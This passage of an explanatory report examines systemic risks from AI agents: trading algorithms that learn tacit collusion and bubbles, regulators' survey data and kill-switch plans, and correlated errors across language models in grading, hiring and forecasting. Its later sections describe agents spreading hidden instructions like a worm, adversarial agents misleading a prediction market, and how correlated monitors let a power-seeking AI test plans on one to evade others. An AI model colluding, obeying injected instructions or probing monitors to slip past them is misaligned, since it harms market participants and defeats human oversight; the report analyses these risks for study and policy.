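The speculators make $10 a share, the amount by which the trend-followers raised the price. The trend-followers paid an average of $119 for shares worth $110. If they also sell as the price falls, the drop will be steeper. In slides for the ECB, Goldstein calls the reversal "crash-like". The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

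A coordinated bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion, because near the price peak each speculator gains by selling first. If two hold equal amounts and one sells everything before the other starts, the first gets $120.50 a share on average and the second only $113.50. A trader that abandons the plan before a large bubble has formed is also difficult to punish. In the simulations, the algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate price trigger, again without communicating.

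The speculators create these bubbles when trend-following is strong. The bubbles also require arbitrageurs who are short of capital, as MotherRock was when it bet against Amaranth, and algorithms that plan ahead. Goldstein reports that Q-learners that only react to past results behaved differently.

Friedman expected speculators who destabilise prices to lose money and drop out. In this market, they profit at the expense of trend-followers. The mechanism he described could still end the scheme, but only if losses drove trend-followers out faster than new ones arrived.

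### Collusion or unfinished learning

The learned caution in noisy markets may result from little more than incomplete training. Dou and colleagues accept that it would not count as collusion by the standards of some earlier research on pricing algorithms, because the other traders don't punish one that deviates. In their March draft, it also depended heavily on the learning rate. The score in the noisy market was at least 0.5 when each new result counted for 1% of an algorithm's estimate, but only 0.1 to 0.2 when it counted for 0.1%, which made the algorithm average over many more rounds.

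An algorithm that learns with this much care can also profit at the expense of a careless rival, so competition between firms should gradually eliminate this kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues reply that when algorithms set their own learning rate, they may all settle on a fast, inaccurate one because they earn more together that way. But this only weakly predicts how trading firms will behave, since their engineers can set the rate themselves and test for the bias.

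Collusion through price triggers is harder to dismiss as a failure to learn, because the algorithms retaliate and the collusion disappears when they can't see the previous price. But it is more sensitive to the settings than the draft suggests by calling it robust. In the quiet market, the score was 0.6 or higher in only five of the 16 combinations of learning rate and exploration.

### From simulations to real markets

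Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, nonstop, that would take between eight months and about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them, where speed is not an obstacle. A full experiment of 1,000 runs took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. However, their algorithms learned alongside the same rivals throughout training. A firm's private simulator would not contain its competitors' actual programs, so algorithms trained separately might not coordinate when they traded against each other.

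The simulated market also keeps the same traders and the same kinds of random shocks for millions of rounds, while real firms enter, leave and update their programs. Goldstein argues that the findings should apply to real markets because AI agents, unlike people in a laboratory, do not know they are in an experiment. This removes one common problem with experiments, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one. For example, price triggers dominated only where noise traders' orders were at most a few per cent of a speculator's, and in most large markets other people's orders are far larger than any one firm's.

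Critics can also object that the algorithms are too simple, since each is a table of 46,500 estimates. But price-trigger collusion grew stronger when Dou and colleagues let the algorithms see a longer history of prices, and their results also held when the market maker used Q-learning. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Its traders behaved broadly as a fully informed, rational trader would, though sometimes less effectively. This makes it plausible that more advanced algorithms could learn a profitable strategy such as a price trigger, but the study compares its traders with a rational benchmark, not with a cartel.

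Evidence from language models is indirect. The LLM traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* predicted that recent price changes would continue, which could make them the trend-followers that planning algorithms exploit. The experiment did not test whether the LLM traders would collude.

In live markets, researchers usually cannot tell which firms use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues cite evidence that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price patterns. These investors match the losers in the paper's simulations, but skilled traders could profit from them without colluding. Outside finance, the paper's March draft cites research linking pricing algorithms to higher prices at German petrol stations. Human traders have also softened competition. In the 1990s, economists found that Nasdaq market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept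 the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more.

Regulators who suspect collusion usually look for messages or evidence of intent, but algorithms that learn from prices leave neither. Limiting the algorithms' memory might disable price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also make the learned caution worse.

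## How closely AI agents now in use resemble these cases

In late 2026, few financial firms let AI agents trade on their own. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

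| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need a person's approval for some steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms. At most 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

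Older programs have done much of the trading in financial markets for years, but the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that trading firms mainly use the newer, more autonomous systems for research, coding and surveillance. Firms find it hard to predict what these systems will do and to set limits for them while markets keep changing. Firms may rely on agents more directly if the agents start to beat older models in tests.

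Some small investors have already gone further. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. In their simulation, a false headline always crashed a thinly traded stock when 400 agents held 300 shares each. Four hundred is only about one in 375 of Robinhood's agent accounts, but for a similar crash, each account would need $30,000 in the same stock and an agent that sold on the same headline. The number of accounts alone does not show how likely that is.

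Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to respond. Seven came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But none of it could place orders, so anyone who wants to trade with one of these designs must write the order-placing code and could add limits there.

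### Shared suppliers and shared advice

Human approval does not make decisions independent if everyone approving them reads advice from the same model. Zhang cites research finding that orders for shares in hard-to-read firms became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Investors' growing reliance on the same models could explain this, but so could other changes in the market.

Today's financial firms resemble the quantitative funds of 2007, which made their own decisions but used similar data and risk software from the same few vendors. In the Bank and FCA's survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of the systems firms considered most important rose from 35% to 53%, although the two surveys covered different firms. According to 凤凰网, 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances.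 A firm that doesn't understand how a supplier's system makes decisions can hardly tell how closely those decisions match its rivals'.

The survey also found that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing arrangements. If one of them breaks down, many firms could lose service at once. This figure is better evidence of a shared risk of outages than of herding, because running in the same data centre does not by itself lead two agents to make the same trade.

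### What officials expect and are preparing for

The Bank of England has grown more worried about AI in markets. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. In October 2025, he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

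The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the concern of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that agents at different firms, responding to similar information, could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can react. This could happen even if each agent did exactly what its owner intended. The committee thinks firms currently make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

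Officials warn about AI trading agents but have not yet seen them cause harm in markets. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classifies the agents as a hazard because no harm had occurred.

Recent sales of gilts (UK government bonds) support the concern about speed. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold so many gilts within a week that the market stopped working properly, and the Bank of England had to buy gilts. Around the start of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, hedge funds with similar, leveraged positions sold about twice as much by value. They spread these sales over a month, so the weekly pace was about half that of 2022, and some hedge funds bought. According to the Bank, the market kept working throughout. The slower pace was probably not the only reason, because other funds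 had also become more resilient since 2022. But agents that sold that much in a few days would leave much less time for buyers to appear.

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, urged central banks to prepare for further surprises from AI. According to Seers (2026), she said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank was also considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the Bank's view that people cannot realistically supervise every action an agent takes.

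A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to recognise their orders. Business Quarter notes that firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. A switch that stopped all trading would avoid this problem, but it would also stop the buyers. Many firms are not even ready to use a switch of their own. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

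The Bank is also testing how agents behave together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's simulations will focus on herding. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are using language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI turmoil is one option for the Bank's next stress test of the whole financial system.

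Such tests matter because rules for individual firms can miss collective behaviour. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, has published 12 practices for responsible AI use, including testing and oversight by managers. A firm could follow all 12 and still sell at the same moment as its rivals. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, some of them about this kind of herding.

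### Correlated errors in hiring, grading and forecasting

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes outside trading. Kim and colleagues studied two sets of multiple-choice answers. In the larger set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair agreed more often than expected by chance.

Models from different companies sometimes gave the same wrong answers. In the smaller set, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Using one to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors on those questions.

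Kim and colleagues then tested what happens when one model grades another. They used the most accurate model from each company or model family as a judge and treated its answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because a judge approves any mistake it also makes.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, with 16 questions that both get wrong. Both are then right on 56. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the 16, and the judge approves answers that match its own, it approves about 66 of the weaker model's answers, including almost ten of its 40 errors. A rival AI that monitors another for dangerous mistakes would likewise miss mistakes that it makes too.

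A third test used 20 models to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues simulated employers filling the same job, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. With the language models, about 20% got none. An applicant's chance of getting at least one interview from the 20 employers was about the same as from 5.6 independent ones, since 0.75^5.6 is about 0.2.

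This comparison exaggerates the shared error. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so good judges would also have rejected them. Some employers would also have picked the same model. But when the models wrongly reject an applicant, employers are unlikely to discover the error, because they never see how well that applicant would have done the job.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which agents bet on the answers to questions. The price of an answer represents the market's estimate of its chance of being right. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, started with $100 each and traded on 50 questions, each with one true and one false answer. An agent bet on an answer only if its confidence in that answer was higher than the answer's price.

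The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market got 67.6% of answers right, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. It brought no clear benefit, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that the market was worse. Accuracy was about the same with five agents as with 40.

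| Who made the forecasts | Error correlation | Equivalent independent forecasters out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model, averaged over four model families | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Copies of Llama in ten different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 |

Roles such as sceptic and domain expert therefore reduced the correlation almost as much as different models did, without a measurable loss of accuracy.

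Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. They compared the same models before and after this stage. In a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. This is good evidence that the training makes copies of one model more alike, but the comparison did not mix companies, so it does not show that rival companies' models become more alike too.

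The questions probably made all these correlations higher. They came from a test of common misconceptions, which many models may have learned from similar text. Each question also had only one false answer, so any two agents that were wrong gave the same answer. Kim and colleagues used questions with several wrong answers and still found substantial agreement.

### What markets have that other settings lack

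Similar errors can have different consequences in different fields. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that systemic risks depend on how the parts of a particular field interact, and that the pattern of a financial collapse probably occurs nowhere else. Software defence and hiring show how much the consequences can differ.

| | Financial markets | Software defence | Hiring |
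|---|---|---|---|
| How an error becomes visible | A price moves away from value | Someone finds or exploits a flaw | Often it doesn't |
| What the agent's owner loses | Its own capital | Data, money or customers | Perhaps a good employee |
| Who can stop the activity | Exchanges, for the markets they run | Each operator, for its own systems | Each employer, for its own vacancies |
| Who can help at the end | Sometimes a central bank or a rich rival | Engineers with backups and patches | A human recruiter |
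| How one failure causes another | Forced sales lower prices for other holders | A compromised system attacks others | Usually it doesn't |

Markets are unusually good at revealing and punishing errors. MotherRock bet against Amaranth too early, but it had a price to bet on, and Amaranth's own losses eventually forced it out. An AI that screens applicants or gives medical advice can repeat a mistake for years because no market price reveals the error and no trading losses force it to stop. Rivals in these settings would have less opportunity and less reason to correct one another than traders do.

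Most other settings also lack leverage, which causes much of the damage in markets. A fund near its borrowing limit that loses money on one asset has to sell others, but a company that fails to stop one attack can keep its other defences running. Ten defenders using the same model may all miss the same flaw, but one defender's failure does not by itself weaken the other nine.

Software can also spread failure through messages. Wang and Saxena warn that a compromised agent can send other agents hidden instructions, which those agents then pass on like a computer worm. If ten agents read each message and each has a 5% chance of obeying it, one compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, so the attack dies out. At 15%, it compromises 1.5 others and the attack grows. This average works like the loop gain in a deleveraging cascade, and diversity again helps only if the agents differ in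 what makes them fail. Wang and Saxena calculate that, with ten readers per message, an outbreak could start even among copies of the most resistant advanced model in one published test.

Evidence from financial markets should apply most directly to AI agents that trade in other markets. Darius and colleagues describe an electricity grid in which trading agents herd or learn to collude over energy prices. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they use mechanisms that researchers have studied in finance. A failure could also do physical damage that a financial rescue would not repair, since a central bank cannot supply electricity during a blackout the way it can buy bonds during a panic.

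### Rivals against an AI that seeks power

None of the market episodes or trading experiments tests whether rival AIs would restrain one that sought power. Amaranth and Knight wanted to make money, so heavy losses either forced them to stop or gave them a strong reason to. An AI that wanted control might accept losses, hide its actions or attack the systems meant to stop it.

The prediction market of Begin and colleagues comes closer, because some of its agents were trying to mislead the others. Its pricing rule makes it expensive to overturn a consensus:

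cost in dollars = 100 × ln((1 − old price) / (1 − new price))

Raising the probability of a false answer from 50% to 90% costs $161. If honest agents have already pushed it down to 10%, raising it to 90% costs $220, and the buyer loses all of that when the answer proves false. Eight adversaries with $100 each could together afford this at most three times.

With two honest agents and eight adversaries, the market was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. When the researchers told adversaries to skip bets against a strong consensus, accuracy rose to 77%. This shows that the cost of betting can protect a market from adversaries who want to save their money. Adversaries without the rule kept betting, and a richer one could have kept going for longer. The result may also overstate the protection, because the agents were overconfident.

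Defenders of the multipolar-balance argument can reply that a group of similar AIs should be compared with a single AI, not with many perfectly independent ones. A single AI has an effective number of 1, so even 2.2 is an improvement. The hiring test is a better example for them, because one employer interviewed 25% of applicants, but about 80% of applicants got an interview with at least one of the 20 employers. If one alert rival is enough to expose a dangerous AI, many similar rivals could still be much safer than none. And where nobody has to sell to repay a loan, the AIs' shared mistakes need not grow into a cascade.

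This reply is strong for errors that one observer can report, provided someone acts on the report. Nobody at Knight acted on 97 emails about its faulty program. More observers also raise more false alarms, which makes real ones easier to ignore. The reply is weaker for runs and cascades, because these can happen only when there are several agents. Thirty investors in a fund may each rush to withdraw before the others, which can't happen when one investor owns the whole fund.

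It is weaker still against an opponent that chooses where to attack. Begin and colleagues point out that correlated agents have predictable blind spots. Suppose each of several monitors misses 30% of threats. If an AI finds a threat that one monitor misses, the chance that a second also misses it is:

0.3 + 0.7 × correlation

If monitors are independent and each misses 30% of plans, a plan that gets past one has a 30% chance of getting past another. That chance rises to 58% at a correlation of 0.40, the figure for different model families, and to 79% at 0.70, the figure for copies of Llama. An AI that could test its plans on one monitor would therefore learn a good deal about how to get past the others.
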